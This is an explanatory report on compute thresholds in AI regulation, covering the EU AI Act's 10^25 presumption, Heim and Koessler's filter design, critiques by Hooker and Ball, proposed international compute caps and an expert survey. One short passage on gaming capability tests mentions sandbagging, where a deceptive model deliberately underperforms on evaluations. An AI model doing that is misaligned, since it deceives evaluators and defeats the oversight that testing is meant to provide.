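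Heim and Koessler argued that the Commission would need to update the European threshold as the most advanced models change. The definition of high impact capabilities refers to the most advanced models and gives no date. Heim and Koessler reasoned that lawmakers would have specified 2024 if they had meant only that year's models, because companies need to know exactly what the law covers. They therefore took the definition to mean the most advanced models at any given time.

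The Commission's own documents offer good support for this. Its 2024 explanation of the rules says that the most advanced models "at any given point in time" may pose systemic risks because they push the state of the art. Article 51 also requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. It can do this through a delegated act, which changes details of a law without a full new legislative process.

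However, the phrase "when necessary" leaves the timing to the Commission, and the article does not specify whether to raise or lower the threshold. It mentions algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold because they make a model of a given size more capable, while cheaper hardware is a reason to raise it because more developers can reach it.

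Whether a threshold should rise or fall over time depends on what it is meant to mark. To keep its threshold at the frontier, the Commission would have had to raise it from 10^25 in July 2024 to about 10^26 by March 2026, if compute had grown at the usual rate. Anderljung and colleagues had suggested lowering a threshold over time so that it would keep catching models of a given capability. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research which found that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling compute about every nine months. At that rate, a threshold of 10^25 would have had to fall to about 2 × 10^24 over the same 20 months, leaving it almost 50 times lower than one kept at the frontier.

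If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26, an older model like GPT-4 would probably no longer fall under the presumption, since outside estimates had put it only somewhat above 10^25. This makes sense if the worry is about undiscovered capabilities, because people have had years to find out what GPT-4 can do. It makes less sense for a model with a dangerous ability that testers have already confirmed, since the model becomes no safer when a competitor releases a better one. The Commission could still designate such models individually, but it would have to build a case for each.

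A law can also make the threshold move automatically. Heim and Koessler described a threshold equal to the compute of the largest existing model, or one order of magnitude below it, though they thought regulators should still be able to adjust it as they learned more about which models were risky. Under such a rule, a developer planning a training run would need to know how much compute its competitors had used. In July 2024, only one of the models thought to exceed the European threshold had an officially reported figure, and the others had only outside estimates. Without compulsory disclosure, companies would have been uncertain about their legal duties, a problem that a fixed threshold avoids.

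Another approach is to compare models' performance instead of their training compute. Rijo quotes a definition of this kind from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. The Forum defines a frontier model as one that outperforms, on standard benchmarks or in assessments of high-risk capabilities, every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. The frontier then moves forward without an official deciding when. But like any test of capabilities, the definition can only be applied to a finished model, so it gives no notice before training.

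### The European threshold in late 2026

The AI Act's threshold is still 10^25, unchanged by the Digital Omnibus on AI. The EU amended the Act through that package in 2026, and the Act will take full effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). *Article 51*, in the European Commission's version of 27 July 2026, has the same presumption as the original Act and the same duty to keep the threshold up to date. Rijo's account of October 2026 also gives 10^25.

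The duties for providers of models with systemic risk have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. A year later the Commission gained the power to enforce them, including by demanding access to frontier models. The unit that evaluates the models has 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

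Because the definition compares a model with the most advanced ones, a provider whose model has barely crossed 10^25 now has a stronger case against the presumption than it would have had in 2024. The Commission could therefore correct an outdated threshold one model at a time, without amending the Act. But each provider must still notify the Commission and assemble evidence about its model's capabilities, which Commission staff must then examine. Epoch AI had already counted 33 models at or above 10^25 by June 2025, as Rijo reports, so a single delegated act raising the threshold could save a small unit a lot of work.

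## 2024: the threshold as an initial filter

The main practical argument for a threshold was that it would spare officials from examining every model. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* counts more than 200 models trained with more than 10^23 operations, compared with two in 2017, and thoroughly testing even one model is slow and expensive. A government looking for dangerous models therefore needs a cheap way to decide which models to examine first.

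Three papers explain how a threshold could help. Sastry and colleagues made the general case in February 2024, and Heim and Koessler worked out the details in May and revised them in August. The third, a law-journal article, describes a threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". Heim co-wrote all three, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem.

Sastry and colleagues write that governments can use compute to see what developers are doing, to steer resources towards particular projects, and to enforce rules, for example by cutting off a company's access to chips. A filter helps with the first of these. Without early notice, a law requiring safety measures during training would be hard to enforce, because nobody outside the company would know the training was happening.

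Sastry and colleagues consider training compute a good high-level proxy for the risk of large general-purpose models, but not necessarily of narrow ones. They report concerns about making it the only basis for policy, and expect better measurements of capabilities to allow better-targeted rules. Heim and Koessler go further by specifying which decisions can be based on compute and which need better evidence.

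### Matching the duty to the evidence

A regulator has to answer five questions about a model that might be dangerous:

1. Does the government need to know about it?
2. Should someone evaluate its capabilities and assess its risks?
3. What precautions should the developer take until the results are in?
4. Which mitigation measures must the developer finally adopt?
5. When can the developer drop the precautions?

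Heim and Koessler would use training compute to decide when to require notification, evaluation and temporary precautions, mainly security against theft. The results of evaluations and risk assessments would then determine final mitigation measures, such as limits on release, and whether developers could relax security. Heim and Koessler consider compute too crude a measure to justify duties that are both burdensome and lasting, which need better evidence.

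The rule exists because a crude measure will often be wrong. If the threshold picks out a harmless model and the developer only has to notify the government, the mistake creates some paperwork. If the developer has to keep the model off the market, its customers lose a useful product. The burden of temporary security falls in between, because the developer can drop the security once tests find no danger.

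Heim had published an earlier version of the argument alone in April 2024. There, a model that exceeds the threshold but then proves low-risk is subject only to the laws that apply to all AI models. Heim would also leave many harms to those laws from the start. For example, if a legal adviser built on a frontier model harms clients, the remedy should come from rules about that use.

Heim reports an argument against requiring developers to register any model with harmful capabilities. Nobody yet knows which evaluations or capabilities such a law should name, so companies would probably game the conditions, and both they and the regulators would face high costs. A threshold on training operations reflects the government's concerns less directly, but a company can tell whether it applies.

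Notification is a light burden only if the regulator can keep what it learns secret. Sastry and colleagues think a regulator with reports on every frontier training run would know so much about the state of the art that it would be a uniquely attractive target for commercial and government spies. Even an employee who left the regulator for a competing AI company could take valuable knowledge along.

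Some proposals would impose much stricter requirements based on compute. One American bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, would require developers to register lower-compute models in advance and run standard tests on them, and to get a permit before training or releasing higher-compute models. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* also mentions proposals to ban training above a still higher threshold, with narrow exceptions such as a multinational safety consortium. Under the proposal in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, only developers who submit to oversight could train potentially risky frontier systems.

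By Heim and Koessler's rule, these proposals rely too heavily on the operation count, because an official who refuses a permit before training has little evidence except that count and the developer's plans. A supporter of permits could answer that waiting for better evidence is dangerous. Sastry and colleagues accept that governments should act in advance against harms too large for anyone to compensate for afterwards, among which they include national security risks and catastrophes. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how likely it is that a model could cause such harm before anyone had evaluated it.

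### The six features

Heim and Koessler list six features that make compute suitable as a filter. They also score it against ten other metrics, including capability evaluations:

| Feature | Why it helps | Training compute | Capability evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks risk | The filter picks out models more worth studying than the rest | Medium | Medium to high |
| Easy to measure | Regulators can apply it to many models | High | Medium |
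| Hard to circumvent | Developers cannot easily avoid scrutiny | High | Low to medium |
| Known early | Precautions can begin with training | Before training | Only after training has begun |
| Verifiable from outside | Regulators need not trust the developer | High | Medium |
| Tracks cost | Small developers stay outside the rules | High | Medium to high |

In their own first-pass judgement, Heim and Koessler score compute below evaluations at tracking risk and above them on everything else, which is roughly what the matching rule requires. A regulator can use compute to pick a few models out of many, then spend more money evaluating those.

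A model's number of parameters is the closest alternative to training compute. Like compute, it is easy to count, known before training and open to outside checks. But a mixture-of-experts design can multiply the parameters without making the model more capable, and a developer can remove many of them after training (pruning) without much loss of performance. Developers find it harder to reduce training compute without losing performance.

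### Why developers cannot easily stay below the threshold

For a given design and training method, a model trained with less compute performs worse. A company that used a tenth of the compute to avoid regulation would get a weaker model, and Heim and Koessler infer that it would usually be less risky too. The company would also have little waste to cut, because compute is so expensive that developers already try to use as little as possible for the performance they want.

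Test scores are easier to manipulate than training compute. A company could train a model to fail the tests regulators use while keeping the abilities those tests should reveal, or it could choose tests that suited it. Researchers call deliberate underperformance "sandbagging", and a deceptive model might do it on its own.

Heim and Koessler's argument is much weaker close to the threshold. If Heron's developer trained on 15 trillion tokens instead of 20 trillion, the model would fall below the American threshold, but its loss would rise by only about 1.5 percent according to Kaplan and colleagues' exponent, and customers might never notice. Training on a tenth of the tokens would raise the loss by about 12 percent. So a developer would sacrifice a lot of performance to bring a very large model below the threshold, but could bring a borderline one below it with almost no loss of performance.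 A regulator can allow for this by setting the threshold somewhat below the level that concerns it, though this would require a few more evaluations.

A developer could also split a training run across several cloud providers, which is the evasion that worried Egan and Heim. Heim replies in the April article that a new generation of models usually needs about ten times the compute of the last. If the threshold is just above the current models, a developer would need more than ten providers to keep each share below it. It would be hard to find that many with enough advanced chips, and harder to do so unnoticed. This argument is weaker for runs closer to the threshold. A run of 2.5 × 10^26 operations would need only three providers to keep every share under 10^26.

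*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* says that companies may also find creative ways to count their operations, and that data centres may move to countries with looser rules. It mentions suggestions that governments monitor compute use below the threshold, or add other criteria such as energy cost and scores on standard tests. Each extra criterion makes avoidance harder but gives up some of the simplicity that made compute attractive.

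Better algorithms are a lawful way to get the same performance from less compute, and Heim and Koessler accept that they weaken the claim over time. Sastry and colleagues thought that scrutiny above a threshold might encourage developers to look for better algorithms, but added that the incentive was already very strong, since a more efficient method lets a company do more with the chips it has.

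### What a filter saves and what it misses

An invented case shows how useful a fairly poor filter can be. Suppose developers have trained 1,000 models and 10 of them are dangerous, though nobody knows which. The government's compute threshold divides them like this:

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | 8 | 40 | 48 |
| Below the threshold | 2 | 950 | 952 |
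| All models | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Suppose a full evaluation takes one person ten weeks. Evaluating every model would take 10,000 weeks, or about 217 people working for a year. Evaluating the 48 above the threshold would take 480 weeks, which ten or eleven people could manage in a year. The regulator saves 95 percent of the work and still examines 8 of the 10 dangerous models. A random selection of 48 models would include, on average, fewer than one dangerous model.

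Five out of six models above the threshold are harmless. That is tolerable if passing the threshold leads to an evaluation. If it led directly to a ban on release, the government would ban 40 harmless models and leave two dangerous ones on the market.

Evaluators also make mistakes. Heim and Koessler stress that it is hard to prove that a model lacks a capability, because a small change in the wording of a prompt can produce a very different answer. If evaluators missed one dangerous model in four, they would identify six of the eight above the threshold, and four of the original ten would go undetected. A more accurate threshold would not catch the two that the evaluators missed.

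The quality of the second stage therefore matters as much as the filter. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* says that developers or their contractors currently assess the risks of some prominent models. The report favours adding independent evaluators, who are more numerous and have fewer commercial ties to the company. But companies' terms of service often prohibit independent evaluation, and in March 2024 more than 350 AI researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for legal protection for it.

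The regulator will also struggle to find the dangerous models its filter misses. Evaluating the 48 models above the threshold shows it that about one in six is dangerous, but tells it nothing about the 952 below. Testing 50 of those at random would give only about a 10 percent chance of finding either of the two dangerous ones. Reports of actual harm or near misses would be a better guide. The California report recommends a reporting system for AI incidents, like those governments run for aircraft and vaccines. Such a system could alert officials to a dangerous small model, though sometimes only after it had hurt someone.

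Sastry and colleagues proposed reviewing thresholds at least once a year. Heim and Koessler thought the US threshold needed checking at least every couple of months. In the hypothetical example, a review might consider lowering the threshold to cover 150 more models, one of them dangerous. Finding the dangerous one would take the regulator another 1,500 weeks of work, and whether that work is justified depends on how much harm the model could do.

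### Older filters

Governments already use crude numbers in this way. Heim and Koessler compare the compute threshold with the US Environmental Protection Agency's screening of contaminated land. Officials measure how much of a chemical is in the soil and compare the result with a screening level. A site below that level normally needs no further study, but if a site is above it, officials investigate and then decide whether it needs to be cleaned up.

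The comparison works better above the threshold than below it. The agency measures the harmful substance itself and calculates its levels cautiously from toxicity and exposure data, so it has good reason to leave alone a site that falls below them. Training compute does not itself harm people, and the American and European thresholds came from the size of existing models. A regulator therefore has less reason to assume that a model below the threshold is safe, and needs another way to find the dangerous ones.

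Their other comparison is with the EU's Digital Services Act, which puts extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. These platforms must assess the risks they create, such as the spread of illegal content, and take measures that suit the risks they find. Heim and Koessler want something close to this for AI, where a threshold determines who must assess risks and the measures depend on the assessment. The number of users is a better indicator than compute in one respect, since a platform's reach directly affects how many people it can harm. But nobody knows how many users a model will have before it is trained.

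Heim's April article lists more ordinary examples, including weight limits for cars and drones and the distance boats must keep from whales. The risk to a whale doesn't change sharply at that distance, but the rule works because boat crews can judge distance more easily than they can judge whether a whale is distressed.

### The exception for very high thresholds

Heim and Koessler object to letting compute determine final mitigation measures, but they think it can be justified if the threshold is high enough to affect only a few well-resourced companies. Their example is Egan and Heim's identity checks on cloud customers, which would affect only a handful of providers. In the April version, Heim had also required that the burden on the companies be fairly low.

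The exception limits the harm from mistakes but doesn't make them less likely. A very large model may be just as harmless as the 40 in the invented case, but its developer can afford an unnecessary safeguard, and few other companies are in the same position. This is a reasonable argument for a moderate burden, but a less convincing one for a ban on release, which could deprive millions of people of a useful model however rich its developer was.

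The identity checks are also a weak test of the exception, because they are cheap enough to satisfy the ordinary rule. An expensive, permanent duty based on compute alone would test it better, but Heim and Koessler give no example of one.

### How well the two laws fit the design

Heim and Koessler thought the American order was in line with their design. Besides the reports on planned training runs and security, it called for the results of red-teaming, in which experts try to make a model do something dangerous. The order did not formally require companies to red-team their models or improve their security, but a company that reported doing neither would have looked irresponsible. Heim and Koessler thought this pressure was appropriate.

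The order covered only the start of the process. Under it, the government would have learned which models to look at and what their developers had found, but the order did not set out what a company had to do if the results were alarming. It also instructed a new AI Safety Institute to develop standards for evaluations, so the evidence for any later decision was still being developed. The Commerce Department proposed detailed reporting rules in September 2024, only four months before the order ended.

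The European Act covers more of the design. Heim and Koessler would let compute trigger most of its duties. They were less sure about the duties to reduce systemic risks and ensure adequate cybersecurity, because under these, crossing 10^25 operations could also determine the final safeguards.

They suggested a reading that avoids this. The Act leaves the details to codes of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, and Heim and Koessler wanted these codes to vary the required measures according to evaluation results. This reading seems better, because a provider that assesses its model and finds no serious risk has little to reduce. The provider of a harmless model would then mostly have to do the assessment, and keep the model secure until it shows that this is unnecessary.

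The Act also partly addresses dangerous models below the threshold, since the Commission can designate them individually. In the invented case, it could designate the two models that the filter missed if someone brought them to its attention. The American order had nothing comparable for general models, although its lower threshold for biological models covered one known gap. The European threshold was therefore the more complete filter, but it relied more on the codes, which were still to come when Heim and Koessler revised their paper in August 2024.

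### The industry's view

By early 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, the leading AI companies' industry body, had concluded in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that compute thresholds are "at best used as an initial filter". A threshold may exclude small models with harmful capabilities, and it may swamp evaluators with harmless large ones. These are the two kinds of mistake in the invented case. The Forum cites Heim and Koessler for its conclusion, so it is endorsing their argument more than reporting an independent finding.

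The brief explains why the safety frameworks that companies write for themselves mostly use thresholds other than compute. A company could limit risk directly, as aviation regulators do when they specify an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour, but AI has no comparable record of past failures from which to estimate such a probability. Most frameworks therefore use capability thresholds. For example, a company might decide in advance that it needs stronger safeguards if a model can give clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen.

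Capability thresholds suit companies because they can test their own models repeatedly during training. A government has to find out that a model exists before it can ask for the test results. The Forum's preference for capability thresholds inside companies is therefore compatible with a legal threshold based on compute, and the European Act allows for both.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI companies, moves further away from compute. It uses pre-training compute as an example of how a proxy can go wrong, and defines frontier AI by performance instead. Its definition covers general-purpose models and systems that are no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. This would include a highly capable model trained with little compute. Like the Forum's definition of a frontier model, it can't identify a model before training, but auditors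 who regularly examine a company's safety practices can wait for test results.

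## 2024 to 2025: why most proposers would not treat compute as a measure of risk

A compute filter works only if models trained with more compute are, on the whole, more dangerous. Heim and Koessler expected this because models trained with more compute make smaller prediction errors, models with smaller errors tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to carry more risk. Each of these relationships has exceptions, so compute is a much poorer guide to risk than to prediction error.

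### From operations to harm

The link between compute and prediction error is the most reliable, because it follows scaling laws. The link between error and capability is less regular. Besides the sudden jumps that worried Anderljung and colleagues, researchers have found tasks on which larger models did worse than smaller ones (inverse scaling). On some of these tasks, even larger models then did better again, so a regulator who had tested only the middle sizes would have been wrong about the next generation.

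Risk depends on many things outside the model. Heim and Koessler point to whether a capability helps attackers more than defenders, how many malicious people can and would use it, and how well society copes with attacks and accidents. Suppose Heron, the hypothetical model from earlier, can find security holes in hospital software. In a country where hospitals install updates within days, the software's makers might use Heron to fix the holes before criminals exploit them. Criminals could use it to shut down emergency departments in a country where hospitals run unmaintained software. The risk would differ between the two countries, although Heron's training compute would be 1.2 × 10^26 operations in both.

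Greater capability can reduce some risks, because a more capable model may be more accurate and harder to trick, and so fail less often. But people also rely on it more, and for more important work, so each failure can do more harm. Heim and Koessler say nobody has the data to tell which effect is larger.

The connection between compute and risk weakens with each link in the chain. Correlation measures how closely two quantities rise together, from 0 for no connection to 1 for a perfect one. Suppose, as an invented example, that each of the three links has a correlation of 0.8, and that each quantity depends only on the one before it, plus unrelated influences. The correlation between compute and risk is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. Squaring this gives the share of the variation in risk that compute accounts for, about a quarter.

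The links are probably not equally strong. If the correlations were 0.95 between compute and error, 0.8 between error and capability, and 0.5 between capability and risk, the correlation between compute and risk would be their product, 0.38, and compute would account for only 14 percent of the variation in risk. A perfect correlation between compute and error would raise this to 16 percent. So counting operations more precisely, or refining the scaling laws, would do little to make compute a better measure of risk.

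A filter can still be useful when the correlation is weak, but it will miss more of the dangerous models. In the invented case of 1,000 models, the regulator examined 48 and caught eight of the ten dangerous ones. If risk and the order of magnitude of compute both follow bell curves, a filter that good needs an overall correlation of just over 0.8. With a correlation of 0.51, the regulator would catch only three or four of the ten, though that is still more than seven times as many as a random selection would find.

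### Hooker's evidence

Sara Hooker, who led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, thought the connection between compute and risk was too weak and unstable to base a law on. She had co-written Anderljung et al. (2023) with 23 others. Her 2024 paper, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, called the existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

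Much of her evidence concerns small models that outperform large ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, did better than Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. Aya 23 8B has less than 5 percent as many parameters as BLOOM, which has 176 billion, but also did better. Hooker also found that on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly published models, the average daily score of the best model with 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from 38.59 percent to 77.15 percent over about two years.

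She attributes the gains to better data and training methods. Developers removed duplicates and low-quality text from their training data, and trained small models on text written by larger ones. They also gave models search tools and longer inputs, which can make models much more capable with little or no extra training compute. Search access might matter for the risks that worry governments, since someone planning a cyberattack or a biological weapon needs up-to-date information.

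These comparisons somewhat overstate the case against compute because they count parameters rather than operations. A small model trained on more data can use as much compute as a larger one, as Chinchilla did compared with Gopher. Aya 23 8B would have needed about 22 times as much training data as BLOOM to use the same compute. The leaderboard also compares models from different years, while Heim and Koessler claim only that more compute gives better results for a given design and training method. But a fixed threshold also applies to models from different years, so the improvement in methods that Hooker documents is still a problem for it.

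Hooker, like Anderljung and colleagues, doubts that anyone can predict which abilities will appear at a given scale. Researchers often fit scaling laws to fewer than 100 models, because each data point requires training another one. Models' skill at writing code has improved predictably over ten orders of magnitude of compute, while other skills have improved erratically. She therefore wants governments to name the risks that concern them, so that scientists can check whether a proposed threshold is related to those risks.

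Some of her objections are about fairness and evasion. A model that serves many languages needs more compute to perform as well in each, so a threshold may burden developers who serve speakers of neglected languages. The American order's lower threshold for biology applied only to models trained primarily on biological sequences, so a developer could keep such data below half of the total and face only the general threshold, which was a thousand times higher. Galactica-120B, a model for scientific text, could already work with biological sequences though it was not trained mainly on them.

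Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with a moving one. She argues that fixed thresholds suit quantities that change little, such as birth weight, which doctors use to decide which babies need extra care. But the compute behind AI models changes fast and is very unevenly distributed. The EU defines the risk of poverty as an income below 60 percent of the median, so the threshold moves with the median. Hooker suggests that regulators could likewise examine the top 5 to 10 percent of each year's models, ranked by an index that combines compute with other measures, such as tests of biological knowledge.

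Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a short version of Hooker's argument for policymakers, adds that gaming the thresholds could distract developers from actual risks. Cohere had an interest in the subject, since it made Command R and Aya 23, two of her examples of successful small models.

### Heim and Koessler's reply

Heim and Koessler answered Hooker in the August 2024 revision of their paper. They accepted that she had raised relevant challenges, and cited her when they called compute a crude proxy. But they thought she lacked nuance about what thresholds should do and described existing laws inaccurately.

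They are right about the laws. Hooker writes that a popular approach has been "to equate" a model's training compute with its propensity for harm, but neither law quite did that. The European Act lets providers contest its presumption, and the American order mostly required reports. The reply also deals well with one of Hooker's main examples, in which two models have the same training compute but only one has had safety training. This would be a serious objection to using compute as a measure of risk, but a regulator using it as a filter would examine both models, and the evaluations should reveal the difference.

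The reply works less well for small models that turn out to be dangerous. Hooker recognises that the thresholds select models for extra scrutiny, but objects that some models that need it will never receive it. Calling the threshold a filter does not answer this objection, because evaluators see only the models above it. Heim and Koessler rely on other rules to catch some of the dangerous small models. They also expected any weakening of the connection between compute and risk to be gradual. One month after their revision, OpenAI released o1, whose gains came largely from reinforcement learning and from the time it spent reasoning about each question.

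Hooker's point about efficiency remains her hardest to answer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites her in calling algorithmic progress the most widely discussed structural threat to governing AI through compute. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) says that a model below a threshold might match one above it if its operator uses enough compute on each answer.

But Hooker's proposal would make a poor filter. Like a threshold tied to the largest existing model, it would leave developers unsure before training whether the rules applied to them, and the index would also need test results. The outcome would also depend on which models the regulator counts. If developers report 400 models in a year, the top 5 percent is 20 models. If hobbyists then report 1,600 small variations on existing models, the top 5 percent becomes 100 models, although nobody has built anything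 more dangerous. Hooker's suggestion of ranking similar models together would reduce this problem. Her ranking is better suited to deciding which finished models need closer review.

### A number that officials can use

Dean Ball, a policy writer who opposed thresholds from the start, had another explanation for their popularity. *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, published in Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional in spring 2024, borrows James C. Scott's idea, from the book *Seeing Like a State*, that governments simplify a complicated society so that they can administer it. Revolutionary France, for example, replaced a confusing variety of local measures with standard units such as the kilogram. Ball argued that policymakers, surprised by ChatGPT, needed to make AI "legible" in the same way, and that an operation count was a simple way to do it.

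If Ball is right, governments would have found thresholds attractive even if compute were a worse guide to danger than it is, so the spread of thresholds from one law to another is weak evidence that they work. They could still be useful, since Heim and Koessler also value compute for being easy to measure and check.

Ball's main objection is that a threshold gives AI companies another reason to reduce the compute they use for a given result, which they already want to do because compute is expensive. American law also regulates banks more strictly once they reach a certain size, and this creates some perverse incentives, but banks generally want to grow. Heim and Koessler argue that thresholds are hard to evade because companies already try to limit their compute. Both arguments can be right, because a developer has little compute to cut in the short term, but over several years the whole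 industry learns to get the same results with less.

According to Ball, that leaves regulators with two bad choices. They can keep raising the threshold to follow the frontier, so that it covers only the largest companies. Those companies already test their models, while smaller ones soon reach the same capabilities below the threshold. Or regulators can leave the threshold where it is and cover more of the industry as compute gets cheaper. Ball preferred to stop using thresholds to trigger regulation of models and to develop voluntary testing standards, though he would have kept reporting requirements at the frontier.

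He was less dismissive of thresholds as a short-term tool. In *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, published on Hyperdimensional in autumn 2024, he wrote that they were fine for making sure that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta talked to the government about their plans, but he objected to them as a basis for lasting rules that impose costs on developers.

The debate became more political in September 2024, when California governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill with a threshold of 10^26 operations. He questioned whether the law should depend on cost and compute or on a system's actual risks. The following month, *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, argued that the thresholds are meant for "anticipated" risks. These come from abilities that no model has yet but that the next ones may develop, such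 as giving an amateur real help with a biological weapon.

The article proposes a threshold between the compute of GPT-4 and that expected of GPT-5. It would be a filter like the one Heim and Koessler proposed. If tests of the models above it found nothing dangerous, the threshold could rise for the next generation. The proposal is a good answer to the complaint that the American threshold covered no existing model.

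A rising threshold solves only part of Ball's dilemma. It can help a government discover a new danger, but it will not stop smaller companies from reproducing that danger later with less compute. *Transformer* acknowledges this problem in a note but does not address it.

*Transformer* also argues that dropping thresholds would hurt start-ups, because regulators would have to test every new model directly, which only large companies could afford. This is a strong objection to a law that requires tests of every developer's models, but it does not apply to Ball's proposal, which would not require any tests.

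In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose a more developed alternative, which is to regulate large AI developers as companies instead of using the properties of individual models as the main trigger. They accept that the law uses proxies "all the time", but argue that compute is a poor one and is getting worse as developers find other ways to improve models. They concede that nobody has devised a better trigger based on a model's properties.

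### Better measures that arrive later or cost more

Heim and Koessler compared compute with several measures that track risk more closely. These are their first-pass ratings for the main ones:

| Measure | Tracks risk | Known before training | Easy to measure | Hard to game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Medium | Yes | High | High |
| Capability evaluations | Medium to high | No | Medium | Low to medium |
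| Effective compute | Medium to high | No | Medium | Medium |
| Risk estimates | High | Yes | Low | Medium |

A risk estimate describes how likely a model is to cause a given harm and how severe that harm would be. It measures what regulators care about, and in principle an expert can make one before training. But experts have few past failures to learn from, and they will probably overlook some of the many ways a general model can cause harm. Heim and Koessler consider risk estimates the ideal basis for deciding on safeguards, but still too immature to use alone and too much work to produce for every model.

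Capability evaluations are more practical, but in 2024 researchers still disagreed about how to do them, and had at least three competing tests for mathematical ability alone. The first paper on evaluating models for dangerous capabilities had appeared only in 2023. Publishing evaluation results can also reveal how much a company's methods have improved, which may intensify competition. Heim and Koessler thought forecasts of capabilities made before training were unreliable because forecasters disagreed so much.

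Effective compute adjusts the operation count for better algorithms. Suppose algorithmic improvements halve the compute needed for a given performance every nine months, the rate mentioned earlier. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations 18 months after a reference date would then perform as well as one trained with four times as much compute using the old methods. The first model's effective compute is therefore 1.2 × 10^26, which is above the American threshold even though its raw compute is well below it.

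Using effective compute would help with the declining reliability of a fixed number, but it requires choosing a measure of performance. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that if the measure is prediction error, effective compute tracks risk no better than raw compute. If it is a test of capabilities, companies can game it, as they can any such test. To calculate effective compute, an outside regulator would also need to know a company's private methods. Heim and Koessler advised governments not to use it yet, though they hoped that better research might make it the "GDP per capita" of AI performance. Companies can calculate it more easily from their own data, and some have used it to decide when to run safety tests.

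This supports the modest role Heim and Koessler gave compute. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) likewise defends compute thresholds more firmly for rules about process, such as registration, than for limits on how developers release their models. It adds that compute and cost may be the only workable proxies until governments have agencies that can evaluate AI systems well.

### Why some researchers would use compute as a ceiling

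Some researchers do want compute alone to determine whether a developer may train a model. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023) drafted a treaty under which member states would ban the development, possession and use of AI systems above a Moratorium Threshold of 10^24 operations. They would regulate systems above a Danger Threshold of 10^21, whose developers would have to show that they follow safeguards such as outside audits. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute above 10^25 operations, so on a plain reading the treaty would have made it illegal.

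Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed a similar ceiling in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The institute, an American organisation, considers superintelligent AI likely to cause human extinction if companies build it with current methods. Under the draft agreement, led by the United States and China, nobody could train a new model with more than 10^24 operations, and runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. People could keep using existing models. To make secret training difficult, the agreement would allow groups of more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, only in monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

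*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a review of how governments might verify such agreements, also lists ceilings proposed by Aguirre and by Al Ramiah and colleagues. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes one proposed by Bilge, who would let only a single international laboratory train models above the ceiling.

| Proposal | Restrictions begin (operations) | Ban begins (operations) |
|---|---|---|
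| Miotti | 10^21 | 10^24 |
| Bilge | 10^23, international laboratory only | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | None listed | 10^25 |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 | 10^24 |
| Aguirre | 10^25 | 10^27 |

The highest ceiling is a thousand times the lowest, so the proposers have no shared calculation of how much compute is dangerous. Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows. They chose a low ceiling because they think setting it too high would be far worse than setting it too low.

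This reasoning does not require compute to measure risk accurately. Suppose a catastrophe would do 10,000 times as much harm as a typical large training run does good. A ban on runs of that size is then worthwhile if more than one in 10,000 of them would end in catastrophe, so it could be justified even if 9,998 of every 10,000 runs it stopped were harmless. Supporters of a ceiling need only an amount of compute below which catastrophe is sufficiently unlikely, even if compute can't show which of two large models is more dangerous.

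Scher and colleagues therefore disagree with Heim and Koessler mostly about how large and how likely the catastrophe is. They say that many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10 percent. They consider a halt worthwhile even though they admit it would sacrifice useful AI, impose costs on industry and give up the American lead. Someone who put the chance at one in a million would want better evidence than an operation count before supporting a ban.

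The ceiling depends heavily on the assumption that small training runs are safe, which better algorithms undermine. If the compute needed for a given performance halves every nine months, a run of 10^24 operations three years from now would achieve what takes 1.6 × 10^25 today. Miotti's treaty calls both its thresholds imperfect proxies and requires a yearly review, with the expectation that the numbers will fall. It also bans human-level AI whatever its training compute. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better algorithms, relying partly on interviews and whistleblowers for enforcement. Inspectors would find such research much harder to check than the number of chips in a data centre.

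### What experts thought

The Centre for the Governance of AI, the University of Oxford and the OECD surveyed a wider group of experts about thresholds in September and October 2024. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) invited 268 members of the OECD's network of AI experts and 111 other AI researchers. Of these 379 people, 166 took part and 116 finished. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

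They agreed that governments should not use compute thresholds alone to decide whether a system poses unacceptable risk (average 1.20). They also agreed, less firmly, that such thresholds could identify systems that need further scrutiny (0.68). If a model crossed one, they thought the company should do additional risk assessments (0.97). These answers are close to Heim and Koessler's position.

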